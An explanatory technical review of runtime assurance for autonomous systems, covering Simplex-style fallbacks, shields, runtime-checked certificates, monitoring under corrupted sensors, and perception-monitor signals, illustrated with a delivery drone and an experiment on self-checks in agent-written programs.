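Building a fallback and proving that it works is often the hardest part. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) notes that engineers can compute a fallback and a switching rule by a standard method when a machine's equations and limits are linear. There is no direct method for nonlinear machines, so several later designs do some of the work while the machine is running instead of before it is used.

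| Design | Established before use | Checked while running |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Simplex | The fallback is safe throughout a known region, and the switching condition is correct | Whether the machine could leave that region before the next check |
| Neural Simplex | The same | The same, and when to return control to the learned controller |
| Black-box Simplex | The checking program accepts only safe plans, and a safe plan exists at the start | Whether each new backup plan is safe |
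| Shield | The shield enforces a temporal-logic property in a finite model of the machine | Whether the proposed action is allowed |
| Neural certificate checked while running | The tools that predict and check the region ahead are correct and fast enough | Whether the certificate holds in that region |

Nesti and colleagues applied a classical Simplex design to a real Furuta pendulum. The monitor combines two angles and two angular speeds into one instability index. States with an index below 1 form an ellipsoid that the team estimates lies inside the recoverable region. The monitor runs every two milliseconds, and computing the index takes less than half a microsecond. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the monitor switched to the safe controller, which brought the rod back towards vertical.

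But the monitor tested only the current state, not the states reachable before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead. They left this prediction out because computing time on the chip was limited and the ellipsoid was a cautious estimate. The omission never caused a failure in their experiments. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no unrecoverable states. These results are good evidence that the switch works on that pendulum, but the induction proof does not apply to the system as built.

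Neural Simplex adds retraining to the classical safety proofs, which hold whether or not the retraining improves the learned controller. While the fallback is in control, the learned controller continues to propose actions without executing them, and the system trains it to avoid unrecoverable ones. Phan and colleagues simulated a rover crossing a field of twelve obstacles, and the fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. They then tested the learned controller alone from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the results are weak evidence of how the controller would perform in a new field.

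Black-box Simplex removes the need to prove the fallback correct in advance. At each step, the learned controller proposes one command. A second controller, which may also be a neural network, extends that command into a complete backup plan, such as pulling over and stopping. A checking program then simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the program stores it and the machine carries out the plan's first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the machine continues with the previously stored plan. The stored plan is always safe because only another safe plan can replace it, so Mehmood and colleagues can prove safety by induction without trusting either controller.

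Tests of Black-Box Simplex used simulated F-16s flying towards one another, with backup plans from neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system. Earlier analyses of that system mostly covered two aircraft. When the networks controlled three aircraft directly, two came within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, and the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen. The checker can let aircraft come within half a foot of the limit when they behave exactly as its model predicts, as they did in simulation, but real aircraft would not.

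Uncertainty makes checking harder because the program must cover every state the machine might reach. Mehmood and colleagues computed those states in about 1.5 milliseconds for seven simulated robots with small errors in measured position and speed, but the robots had simple linear equations of motion. The F-16 model is nonlinear, with 240 variables for fifteen aircraft, and Mehmood and colleagues describe this kind of computation as currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

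A shield is a program that corrects a learned controller's actions. Engineers synthesise it automatically from a property in temporal logic and a finite model of the machine. Suppose a drone flies one kilometre at a time, either away from home or towards it. Each kilometre uses one unit of charge in still air and two in a headwind. The property is that the drone never runs out of charge away from home. The synthesis program first marks every state that violates the property. It then repeatedly marks any state from which every available action could lead to a marked one. One kilometre from home with one unit of charge is such a state, because of the possible headwind. When no more states can be marked, the unmarked ones are the recoverable states. Here, they are the states with at least two units of charge per kilometre from home. At three kilometres with nine units left, the shield blocks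 a flight further out, because the drone could end up four kilometres away with only seven units.

The calculation produces the recoverable region, the fallback and the switching rule together. But Phan and colleagues point out that the original shielding method works only for finite sets of states and actions. For a machine with continuous speeds and positions, engineers need a finite approximation, and the proof then depends on that approximation representing the machine faithfully.

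*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) uses a neural network as a safety certificate. The network gives each state a score, which must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. Where the score is zero or more, it may fall only at a limited rate, and at zero it may not fall at all. If these conditions hold everywhere, the machine can never reach an unsafe state. But checking them everywhere takes a lot of computation. A grid with 100 points along each of six dimensions has a trillion points to check, while a single path through the same space might need checks at about a hundred.

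Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate only in the region the machine could reach soon. If the monitor observes the machine every ε seconds and the fail-safe action needs *h* seconds, each check must cover the next 2ε + *h* seconds. One ε allows for the time the check takes, and the other for the wait until the next verdict. For the car above, with ε = 0.5 s and 4.2 s to stop from 21 m/s, each check must cover 5.2 s. They prove by induction that a positive verdict is always correct, provided the predicted region really contains the machine's path and each check finishes within ε. A negative verdict may be a false alarm, because the certificate might fail only at a point the machine would never have reached.

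### Handing over too often

The safety theorem holds even for a supervisor that never lets the learned controller act, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. It states that the learned controller keeps control at every step if three conditions hold: the learned controller proposes only recoverable commands, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checking program accepts every safe plan. Real components do not fully meet these conditions, so the number of unnecessary handovers has to be measured in experiments. In simulations with four F-16s, both the original system and black-box Simplex avoided collisions. The original system turned the aircraft so early that they never came closer than 5,342 feet. With black-box Simplex they came as close as 1,600 feet and flew much straighter paths.

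The braking condition is also more cautious than it needs to be, because it assumes the greatest possible acceleration even when the learned controller is proposing to slow down. At a gap of 50 m, it forces full braking, although the car needs only 45.85 m if the controller proposes to slow at 2 m/s² until the next check. Mitsch and colleagues proved a second condition that uses the proposed acceleration instead of the maximum, so full braking becomes a last resort. This avoids much harsh braking, but the proof must also assume that the car carries out the proposed acceleration accurately.

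Switching back and forth is another problem. In the original Simplex architecture, a learned controller that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed off until someone re-enabled it. Newer designs return control automatically, but only once the machine is well inside the recoverable region. Nesti and colleagues wait for the instability index to fall from 1 to 0.1. At full speed, Phan and colleagues' rover must be at least 0.41 m from an obstacle to be recoverable, but it returns to its learned controller only at 0.81 m.

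Training can make handovers more frequent. Phan and colleagues trained some controllers for an inverted pendulum behind a filter that replaced every unrecoverable action with a safe one, so the controllers learned only from the safe actions. When they tested these controllers without the filter, all 1,000 runs ended in an unrecoverable action. Controllers that had received a penalty for such actions produced none. A controller that has never experienced the consequences of a bad action may keep proposing it and always need the filter.

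### When the measured state may be wrong

Every switching condition above uses an estimate of the machine's state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can access the full state, and add that reconstructing it from partial observations is error-prone. Small errors are manageable, since Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot remains passively safe if it adds the largest possible position error to the required gap, as in the 3 m row of the table above. If that largest error comes from a statistical bound, the guarantee holds only with some probability.

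No reasonable allowance for error would correct for a missed obstacle. When one of the rover's sensors detects nothing, it reports its maximum range of two metres. Similarly, if a car's learned detector misses a pedestrian, the supervisor receives the reading for an empty road. The switching condition would then be satisfied until the moment of impact.

Al-Eryani's paper shows when a supervisor can evaluate its switching condition even if some measurements are arbitrarily wrong. The setting is a mobile phone network in which a learned policy controls the load on each cell. Some of the monitor's measurements come from handsets, which an attacker may own.

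Suppose a car has several distance sensors that give exact readings, except that at most one can be wrong. If two sensors read 60 m and 45 m, the supervisor cannot determine which is wrong. If a third also reads 60 m, the 45 m reading must be wrong. To tolerate *q* wrong sensors, the car needs 2*q* + 1 of them, because with only 2*q*, half could give one distance and half another, and either half could be wrong. Al-Eryani's condition, 2*q*-sparse observability, extends this to sensors that measure different things. It requires that if any 2*q* measurement channels are removed, the remaining measurements over time still determine the state, given a model of how the system changes.

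Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor that hands over to the fallback only when the system has actually left a fixed trigger region. If the condition holds, the monitor can guarantee safety against any *q* corrupted channels. If it fails, a safe state and an unsafe one can produce identical measurements. The proof of necessity also assumes that the learned controller can drive the system into these indistinguishable states.

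The monitor needs only the quantities that appear in the safety limit, which may be less than the whole state. In a simulated network of six cells, the system tolerated one corrupted channel when the limit applied to every cell, two when it applied to a single cell, and three when it applied to the total load.

A supervisor can still keep the system safe when the condition fails, but only by giving up some use of the learned controller. With readings of 60 m and 45 m, it can act on the 45 m. In general, it hands over whenever any state consistent with the measurements lies outside the trigger region. Al-Eryani proves that this is safe under bounded noise whether or not the observability condition holds. To avoid unnecessary handovers as well, the system must satisfy

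γ ≥ 2*n*/(τ − τ₀)

Here γ measures how clearly a change in the safety-relevant quantity still shows up after the worst 2*q* channels are removed, and *n* is the noise limit. The learned controller should be able to run freely while that quantity is below τ₀, and the monitor switches to the fallback when its worst-case estimate of the quantity exceeds τ. In the simulated network, γ was 0.913, τ was 0.30 and τ₀ was 0.20, so the noise could be at most about 0.046. In one simulated attack, a monitor that accepted a single explanation of the measurements let the load deviation reach 52.9 times its limit, while one that considered every explanation kept it to 0.58 times the limit. The attacker could still force the second monitor into fallback at will.

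Adding trusted measurements helps more than adding doubtful ones. When Al-Eryani increased the number of counters computed inside the base stations from two to three, the system could tolerate corruption of all six handset channels, because the three counters alone were enough to determine the state.

These numbers come from a linear model of one kind of network, and the theorems assume that the model is exact. The argument about identical measurements is much more general and applies whether an attacker or an honest mistake produced the wrong readings. Three cameras that feed the same neural network may all miss the same child, which counts as three wrong channels. The delivery drone has only one camera, and its altimeter and satellite receiver cannot detect who is on the pad. If its supervisor allowed for a wrong camera label, it could never rule out a child on the pad, and the drone would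 never land.

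## How the controller checks its own assumptions, and how often the checks work

The delivery drone can land only if its supervisor assumes that the camera and the classifier work. It cannot prove this, but it can check during each flight for signs that the assumption has become false. Researchers have proposed several ways to build such checks into rule-based agents. An experiment in November 2026 measured how often similar checks raise an alarm when something has gone wrong.

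Suppose moisture gets into the drone's camera housing. In the first week, it blurs some images so badly that the classifier returns no label. By the second week, the mist is thick enough to hide a person, and the classifier returns "clear" with a high score for every image of the pad. A supervisor can easily detect a missing label, but a wrong one is much harder to detect.

### One specification for the proof and the monitor

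Assumptions about the environment make proofs faster but can hide defects, as they did in the cruise control. For the drone, engineers might assume that every picture produces a label. This rules out "no answer", reducing the supervisor's possible inputs from six to four. But one version of the four-rule program wrongly descended when given the sequence "clear", "occupied", no answer. Under the new assumption, AJPF would never try that sequence, so the defective program would pass verification.

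Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, proposed writing each assumption once and generating two programs from it: the environment that AJPF explores, and a monitor that runs alongside the finished machine. Their notation, called trace expressions, defines which sequences of events may occur. A simplified version for the drone is

`Ready = (takePicture : Waiting) ∨ (any other event : Ready)`

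`Waiting = label : Ready`

The colon means "followed by" and ∨ means "or". Taking a picture moves the monitor from Ready to Waiting, where the only event it accepts is a label.

For the proof, a translator turns the expression into Java code that chooses at random among the permitted inputs. After a picture, the code offers only inputs that include a label. In flight, the monitor checks real events against the same expression. Suppose the classifier labels one picture "clear" and the next "occupied", then returns nothing for the third. The monitor is then in the Waiting state when the defective program commands a descent. No transition fits, so the monitor reports an error in the same cycle that the hidden defect appears. If the error activates the fallback, the drone climbs.

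The monitor reacts only to events, however. If the whole program froze after taking a picture, no event would arrive and the monitor would report nothing until the system shut down. Engineers would need a separate timer for that case.

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, added a more readable language for writing the assumptions, which a compiler turns into trace expressions. It has three forms of constraint:

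| Form | Example for the drone | What the monitor reports |
|---|---|---|
| When | When the drone believes the pad is clear, it believes the landing marker is in view | "Clear" without a marker in view |
| Before | The drone believes the lens test has succeeded before it believes the pad is clear | "Clear" before any successful lens test |
| Cause | Taking a picture causes a label | Another action before the label |

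The "before" form checks only that the earlier belief has occurred at some point. The generated code records that occurrence and never resets the record, so one lens test before take-off satisfies the constraint for the whole flight, even if the lens mists over later.

These monitors need little computing time. In the cruise control, the monitor took about half a millisecond per event, and this did not increase as the sequence grew to 500 events. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) reports the same pattern more generally, with total checking time usually growing in proportion to the number of events.

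An error means that the machine has left the conditions that the proof covers. Ferrando and colleagues point out that this need not be dangerous, since a driver who presses both pedals may not crash. They leave distinguishing harmless violations from dangerous ones to later work. During testing, they suggest that developers correct the assumption and repeat the proof. In use, the machine could hand control to a person or a fail-safe system, or reason about whether it is still safe. They had not yet proved that the generated environment always matches the trace expression, so the method relies on the translator being correct. Research on the notation continues in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026).

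By the second week of mist, every picture produces a label again and the monitor reports no error. Its verdict stays "unknown" as long as a later picture could go without a label, so the lack of an error does not confirm that the camera works. The "when" constraint might help if ordinary image-processing code, separate from the classifier, looks for the marker, because a lens too misted to show the marker would then violate the constraint. But a bold black-and-white marker might still be visible through mist that hides a child in a grey coat.

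### Recording that a component has become unreliable

One missing label may mean only that one image was blurred, so the supervisor needs a record of the camera's performance over time to detect that it is failing.

Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, propose that a belief-desire-intention agent maintain a "self-model" that describes everything it can do. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and postconditions, which are its expected effects. The agent also has conditions for deciding that the action has succeeded, has failed or should stop early. A record for the drone's vision module might look like this:

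| Part of the record | Entry for "inspect pad" |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The drone is within 30 metres of the pad |
| Expected effect | The supervisor has a new label for the pad |
| Success | A label arrives within 0.1 seconds |
| Failure | 0.1 seconds pass without a label |
| Abort | The monitor raises an alarm during the inspection |
| Status | Functional |

An action starts as "functional", becomes "suspect" when it begins to fail, and becomes "deprecated" after repeated failures. After an isolated failure, the agent only tries the action again. Once an action is deprecated, the agent searches for another with the same effects and changes its plans to use it. If it finds none, it may learn a new description of what the failing action can still do.

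Stringer and colleagues do not specify how many failures should lead the supervisor to deprecate an action. A lower threshold would deprecate faulty actions sooner, but also healthy ones more often. Suppose a healthy camera fails to produce a label for 1% of images, independently, and the supervisor deprecates it after three missing labels in a row. At ten images a second, a healthy camera would be deprecated about once in 28 hours of flight. A camera that loses half its labels would be deprecated after 1.4 seconds on average. But real failures often come in bursts, for example when the sun shines into the lens, so a healthy camera would probably be deprecated more often.

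The paper is a proposal, and it acknowledges that the ability to detect persistent failures did not yet exist. Its monitoring algorithm compares an action's actual effects with the expected ones and starts changing the plan at the first mismatch, without counting failures. The paper also warns that learning from failure may be unsuitable for drones, for which a controlled stop might be better.

The record works in the first week of mist, when labels go missing, but in the second week it shows a perfect module because a label arrives on time for every picture. Stringer and colleagues assume that all the reports the agent receives are correct. This is a reasonable starting point for their main example, a Mars rover driving between waypoints, because the rover can measure its position and the time and energy it used. The drone has no similar way to check whether a label is right.

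### Verifying the new plan

Once the supervisor has deprecated "inspect pad", it needs another way to check whether anyone is on the pad. Suppose the drone also carries a laser scanner that detects objects there but takes two seconds per scan. Scanning has the same effect as using the camera, so the supervisor could substitute it.

However, the four-rule program continues an approved descent when it receives no answer. This is reasonable when the next image arrives a tenth of a second later, but with the scanner, 19 of every 20 cycles have no answer, so the drone could keep descending for almost two seconds after a child ran onto the pad. A property that limited how many cycles the drone may descend without a new answer might hold for the old plan and fail for the new one.

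Stringer and colleagues therefore expect to re-verify changed plans with AJPF. They suggest that a replacement with the same effects may not require checking the whole system, but they don't say when it is safe to skip that check. The scanner case shows that the description of those effects would have to include their timing.

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) studies how to reduce the computation these repeated checks require. Its agents follow finite-state plans, and model checking verifies the plans before use and after every change. When a check fails, the counterexample helps the agent choose a different change or repair the plan.

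Gordon proved that some kinds of change always preserve certain classes of property, so those properties don't need to be checked again after such a change. For example, deleting an option from a plan cannot create a new sequence of actions, so if the plan never allowed the drone to descend during an alarm, it still won't after the deletion. But the deletion could break the property that the drone eventually gets home, because the deleted option might have been its only way back.

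For changes without such a guarantee, Gordon developed algorithms that recheck only the affected parts of a plan. One was up to half a billion times as fast as a complete check. The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of agents, because the checker has to cover every combination of their states. Gordon's example of two planetary rovers with two states each and a lander with three has 12 combinations, but ten agents with three states each have 59,049.

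A real supervisor program is much harder to check than these small plans. AJPF took almost two hours to verify the fuel property of the unmanned aircraft, which is too long for a delivery drone to hover while waiting for a proof. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) suggest doing the verification in advance, using a model in which different subsystems may fail at any time. The drone could then take off with an already verified plan for flying without its camera. This covers only the failures that engineers included in the model.

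### Checking compliance while running

Fisher and colleagues use the term "self-certification" for checking whether a machine remains within the bounds under which a regulator approved it. The machine compares a self-model, which describes how each component should behave, with a safety model, which contains the limits and assumptions from the certification documents.

For example, the self-model might record that a sensor provides 20 readings a second. If the rate drops to 10, the agent can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned and ignore it, rely on other sensors or notify an operator. Fisher and colleagues add that a sensor that provides wrong values at the right rate is often harder to detect. The drone's misted camera has this fault by the second week.

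Their longer example is an unmanned aircraft that must send its flight status to the ground at least once a second. The requirement is

□◇≤1 send(flightStatus, user)

where ◇≤1 means "within one second". The self-model states that the antenna is working if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. When the health monitoring system detects damage, the agent adds the belief that the antenna is not working. A safety monitor then concludes that the aircraft cannot send, so it has violated the requirement.

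Strictly, the formula implies only that sending or receiving has failed, so an alarm does not identify which. Fisher and colleagues have the agent investigate further. If only receiving has failed, the aircraft still meets the requirement. Otherwise, it may find another way to communicate, or it may have to make an emergency landing.

The drone's approval might require daylight, wind below ten metres per second and a classifier that misses no more than one person in 10,000. The drone can measure the light and the wind, but not the miss rate, because it does not know which of its "clear" labels are wrong. People could estimate the miss rate later by labelling a sample of its images, and companies can track such rates across a fleet as safety performance indicators, but neither would protect the child during this landing.

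Fisher and colleagues described a design but did not test it. They expected engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because certification documents are long and informal. In a later doctoral thesis on autonomous aircraft, Schirmer (2026) showed how aviation safety documents map to runtime monitors.

### Changes, failures and causes

A misted lens lowers the contrast of every image. A monitor that has recorded the normal range of contrast, or one that uses signals from inside the neural network, could therefore detect a change. But fog in the garden also lowers contrast, and the classifier may still find people in it, so detecting a change does not establish that the classifier has failed.

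To detect a failure, the supervisor needs evidence about the result. A pressure sensor under the pad might register a person while the classifier returns "clear". This would show that the label was wrong, but not whether the cause was mist, a loose lens or a faulty software update. The drone can abandon the landing without knowing the cause, but a technician needs to know it to choose the right repair.

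### An experiment with programs that check themselves

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, measured how often rule programs detect their own failures. Language-model agents wrote the programs and improved them through repeated trials. Each program then ran without a language model choosing its actions.

Three of the five tasks were games: Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers; Kangaroo, in which the player climbs through levels; and Craftax, a survival game. In the fourth task, service autoscaling, the program adds and removes computing capacity to keep a simulated online service within its targets. In the fifth, AppWorld, it compiles a daily report from information in several applications.

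The agents were instructed to write down the assumptions behind each rule, with a check that ran at every step. Each check could confirm the assumption, contradict it or give no verdict. Outside AppWorld, an assumption counted as broken once it had at least three contradictions and more contradictions than confirmations. A broken assumption raised an alarm. This method resembles the capability record but has a definite rule for when to stop trusting an assumption.

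Cao and colleagues then changed the environment, for example by altering what an action did or delaying an observation. Separate AI sessions that had not seen the programs wrote most of the changes, and the researchers aimed to keep only changes that left the task possible. A program failed if it kept less than half of its original performance over ten runs. Its checks missed the failure if they raised an alarm in fewer than half of those runs.

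The table gives results for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The 95% intervals allow for variation in both the programs and the changes.

| Task | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% (32–71%) | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% (13–91%) | 9% | 18% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% (29–92%) | 8% | 0% |
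| AppWorld | 28 | 89% (64–100%) | Not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The outcome rule raises an alarm if a run's success count, such as the number of divers rescued, is less than half the program's average over 20 normal runs. The general monitor learns the normal ranges of many statistics from the same 20 runs and raises an alarm when a new run leaves those ranges. In Craftax, the general monitor detected every change, but this was useless because it also raised an alarm on 68% of unchanged days.

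The outcome rule succeeds partly because Cao and colleagues define failure by a comparison very similar to the one the rule makes. Still, in three tasks the programs had access to information that would have revealed most of their failures. In AppWorld, a program cannot observe whether its report is correct, so it cannot use the rule. The rule would also be a poor safeguard for the drone, because it raises an alarm only at the end of a run, when the child may already be hurt.

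### Checks that never apply

A correct check can miss a total failure, as happened with one Seaquest program. The program assumed that touching a diver would add one to the number of divers on board, and its check returned a result only when the submarine touched a diver. When Cao and colleagues made nearby divers swim away, the submarine no longer touched any, so the check never returned a result. Rescues fell from 3.6 per run to zero, and no alarm sounded in any of the ten runs.

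The check had the form "if the submarine touches a diver, the count rises". Like the collision-avoidance property of the unmanned aircraft, it cannot fail if its condition is never met. An equivalent check for the drone would be "if the label is 'occupied', the laser scanner also detects something". When the lens is misted, the label is never "occupied", so the check never applies.

To test whether narrow checks explained the misses, Cao and colleagues left the programs unchanged and added statistics for the checks to monitor. Adding statistics known to respond to the change cut the misses from 52% to 4% in Seaquest, from 65% to 4% in service autoscaling and from 48% to 20% in Kangaroo. Adding the same number of unrelated statistics made almost no difference. Adding 32 statistics chosen at random reduced the misses to 4%, 4% and 15% respectively. This is strong evidence that the records contained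 the necessary information but the checks did not use it.

Making the existing checks more sensitive caused too many false alarms. In Seaquest, an alarm that sounded after a single contradiction, regardless of confirmations, missed only 11% of failures but also sounded in 79% of unchanged runs. Counting how often each check was confirmed worked much better. An alarm based only on unusual numbers of contradictions missed 61% of failures. Adding unusual numbers of confirmations reduced the misses to 15%, with false alarms in about 4% of unchanged runs. The researchers chose these settings using the same data. With the settings fixed, the rule missed between 11% and 20% of failures in other groups of Codex programs, and 48% in service-autoscaling programs written by six other models.

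A drone operator could apply the same idea by making sure the important check always applies. Before each flight, the drone could photograph a dummy at the depot, and the supervisor could block take-off unless the photo was labelled "occupied". This would detect the camera's condition in the second week, but not mist that formed after take-off.

### Telling the agent what the checks are for

Cao and colleagues next added a paragraph to the instructions explaining that the program would run unattended, that only a broken assumption could bring the agent back for repairs, and that false alarms would bring it back needlessly. With this paragraph, new Codex programs missed 6% of failures in Seaquest instead of 69%, and 0% in AppWorld instead of 95%. The researchers had wrongly predicted, in writing, that the checks would still miss at least 30% in Seaquest and at least half in AppWorld.

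In Seaquest, all 16 new programs set a deadline for making progress, such as a maximum time between deliveries of rescued divers. None of the programs written under the standard instructions did. Without these deadlines, the new programs would have missed 70% of their failures, so the paragraph had not improved their other checks.

Besides explaining a purpose, the paragraph asked for assumptions that would break whenever the game no longer let the program achieve its mission, which is close to asking for a progress check. The AppWorld result is more impressive because the programs could not observe their own success. Codex instead compared different ways of obtaining the same information, such as checking that a filtered search returned the same items as filtering the full list. For the drone, the equivalent check would compare every camera label, including "clear", with a laser scan.

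Three models with downloadable weights did not benefit in the same way. Their AppWorld programs missed 94%, 51% and 86% of failures without the added paragraph, and 84%, 87% and 100% with it. The 51% was misleading because half of that model's programs raised an alarm every day, whether or not anything had changed. Cao and colleagues did not test these three models with the paragraph on the other tasks.

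### What false alarms cost

An alarm was valuable in this experiment because the agents could usually repair their programs. Without being told what had changed, Codex repaired 69 of the 77 failures that had raised no alarm in Seaquest, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. In Seaquest, a detailed report worked no better than an alert alone. A supervisor may therefore not need to identify the cause of a failure if a person or another system can investigate it.

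A false alarm can use up the opportunity for repair. Cao and colleagues reconstructed ten-day Seaquest deployments from recorded runs. Each deployment allowed only one repair session, and the environment changed before day 4. Of 61 failed deployments, the programs' own checks called for a repair after the change in only 15. In 22 they never called for one, and in the other 24 they had already used the session on a false alarm before the change.

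The general monitor detected changes well but did not separate harmful changes from harmless ones. It rarely raised an alarm in unchanged runs, but it raised one in 52% to 69% of cases where the environment had changed and the Codex programs in Seaquest, Kangaroo and service autoscaling still worked. The outcome rule raised an alarm in at most 11% of such cases.

The harm from unnecessary repairs depends on how much working time each one takes up. In 48 service-autoscaling deployments, some with harmless changes, the programs achieved 74% of their original ten-day performance with their own checks and 89% with the general monitor. The general monitor triggered a repair in 83% of deployments, compared with 42% for the programs' own checks. If each repair lost a full day's work, the results would fall to 81% with the general monitor and 70% with the programs' own checks. The programs' own checks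 would be better only if a repair lost more than 3.7 days' work.

False alarms are a greater problem when failures are rare. The improved Seaquest checks caught 94% of failures and raised false alarms in 10% of unchanged runs. If a drone's checks had the same rates and its lens misted over on one flight in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms for every correct one. False alarms were much more common when Cao and colleagues told Codex to monitor every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest. Those monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged runs.

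### How far the results apply to supervisors

Language models wrote all the programs in this experiment, and the programs played games or managed software rather than supervising a learned component. The miss rates therefore cannot be applied to a drone's supervisor, especially one that engineers wrote by hand and tested against deliberate faults. The agents had no comparable incentive to write good checks, because the improvement process selected programs only for their performance on the task. The problem of a check that never applies is more general, because it follows from the check's logic regardless of who wrote it.

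The rates are also uncertain for the programs that Cao and colleagues did test. Five changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures across programs with and without checks, so a different set of changes might have given a different result. When the researchers combined all the programs with checks written under the standard instructions, the intervals for the share of missed failures were 40% to 83% in Seaquest, 8% to 100% in Kangaroo and 44% to 83% in service autoscaling. The AppWorld interval, 73% to 93%, was the only one entirely above 50%.

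## Tests of monitors that judge a learned component's outputs

Before the drone descends, its supervisor has to check whether the classifier's latest label is right. Detecting a change in the surroundings is not enough, because the change may or may not harm the classifier. A monitor for this check computes a signal for each output, such as the classifier's confidence, and either accepts the output or raises an alarm.

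### Signals that a supervisor can read

A classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible label. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into scores that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the network's highest softmax score is below a threshold. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 5.0 for "clear" and 1.5 for "occupied" give "clear" a score of 0.97, and so do logits of 1.0 and −2.5. The energy score, ln Σ exp(*z*ⱼ), where *z*ⱼ are the logits, distinguishes the two cases. It is 5.03 in the first and 1.03 in the second, where the logits give less evidence for either label. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, warn that softmax only normalises the logits and often produces overconfident scores.

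A classifier's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that 97% of labels with a score of 0.97 are correct. To measure this, engineers group test images by score. Suppose 600 images have an average score of 0.97 and 95% of their labels are right, while 400 have an average of 0.80 and 70% are right. The average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.052. This is called the expected calibration error. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a constant that engineers choose using held-out images. Dividing by 2 would lower the drone's 0.97 to 0.85.

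Calibration makes a score easier to interpret, but it doesn't show which labels are wrong. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and gives every label a score of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. With only two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change how the images rank by confidence, so a monitor catches the same errors as before once its threshold is adjusted to the new scores. A well-calibrated classifier may also become poorly calibrated under distribution shift.

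Other monitors look inside the network, where each layer represents an image as a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features *x* are from the average *μ* for a class:

*d* = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features normally vary. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. If an image differs from the average by 2 in both, it is one standard deviation away in the first and four in the second, so *d* = √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1.

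A box monitor records the smallest and largest value of each feature on the training images and raises an alarm when a new image's features fall outside those ranges. Some monitors save memory by recording only which neurons are active, and others use rules mined from the activations of a network such as TaxiNet, which is used for aircraft taxiing. The best layer to monitor varies. According to *TRIM* (2026), which monitors object detection in laser scans, early layers are more informative than the last one for this task because they preserve more spatial detail.

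Disagreement among models is another signal. If four of five separately trained networks return "clear" and one returns "occupied", the supervisor can treat the split vote as a warning. Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar spread from one network by randomly switching off neurons on repeated passes. Conformal prediction indicates uncertainty by returning a set of labels. Ensembles and dropout need extra computing time, and they don't help when every network or pass makes the same mistake.

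A supervisor can also check whether outputs are consistent with each other and with physical rules. A person cannot leave the pad and return within 0.2 seconds, so a detection that disappears and reappears that quickly is suspicious. Ferreira and colleagues point out that other sensors can check geometric outputs but not purely semantic ones. For example, a laser scanner can confirm that something is on the pad, but not that it is a child.

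### From a noisy signal to a decision

A monitor raises an alarm when a signal crosses a threshold. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) derived thresholds for a runway detector from its training images. They measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixels are) and amount of edges. For each property, they fitted a probability distribution and marked the most extreme values, for example those beyond a 1% quantile. The monitor rejects an image if any property is extreme, so false alarms from the four tests add up. If each test flags a different 2% of ordinary images, the monitor rejects 8% of them.

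Suppose the drone's monitor flags 5% of images from a healthy camera and 60% from a misted one. At ten images a second, a supervisor that acts on every flag would interrupt a healthy drone about once every two seconds. It could instead require flags on at least three of the last five images. The chance of an alarm in any five-image window is then 0.12% for the healthy camera and 68% for the misted one, but the alarm can't sound until the third flag. These figures assume that flags occur independently, but like missing labels, they may come in bursts. A child whose coat matches the pad may also go unnoticed in all five images.

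A monitor that re-examines a network's input is more useful if it analyzes that input differently from the network. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) tested such a monitor for emergency drone landings. The main network searches a reduced-resolution image for landing areas, and the monitor then examines each candidate at full resolution.

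The supervisor also needs a stricter rule for trusting the camera again, for the same reason that the rover's learned controller regained control only well inside the recoverable region. If one unflagged image were enough, the supervisor would trust the misted camera again after 2.5 images on average. If the rule requires 20 unflagged images in a row, a healthy camera takes about 3.6 seconds to meet it, while the misted one would take about 175 days if flags were independent.

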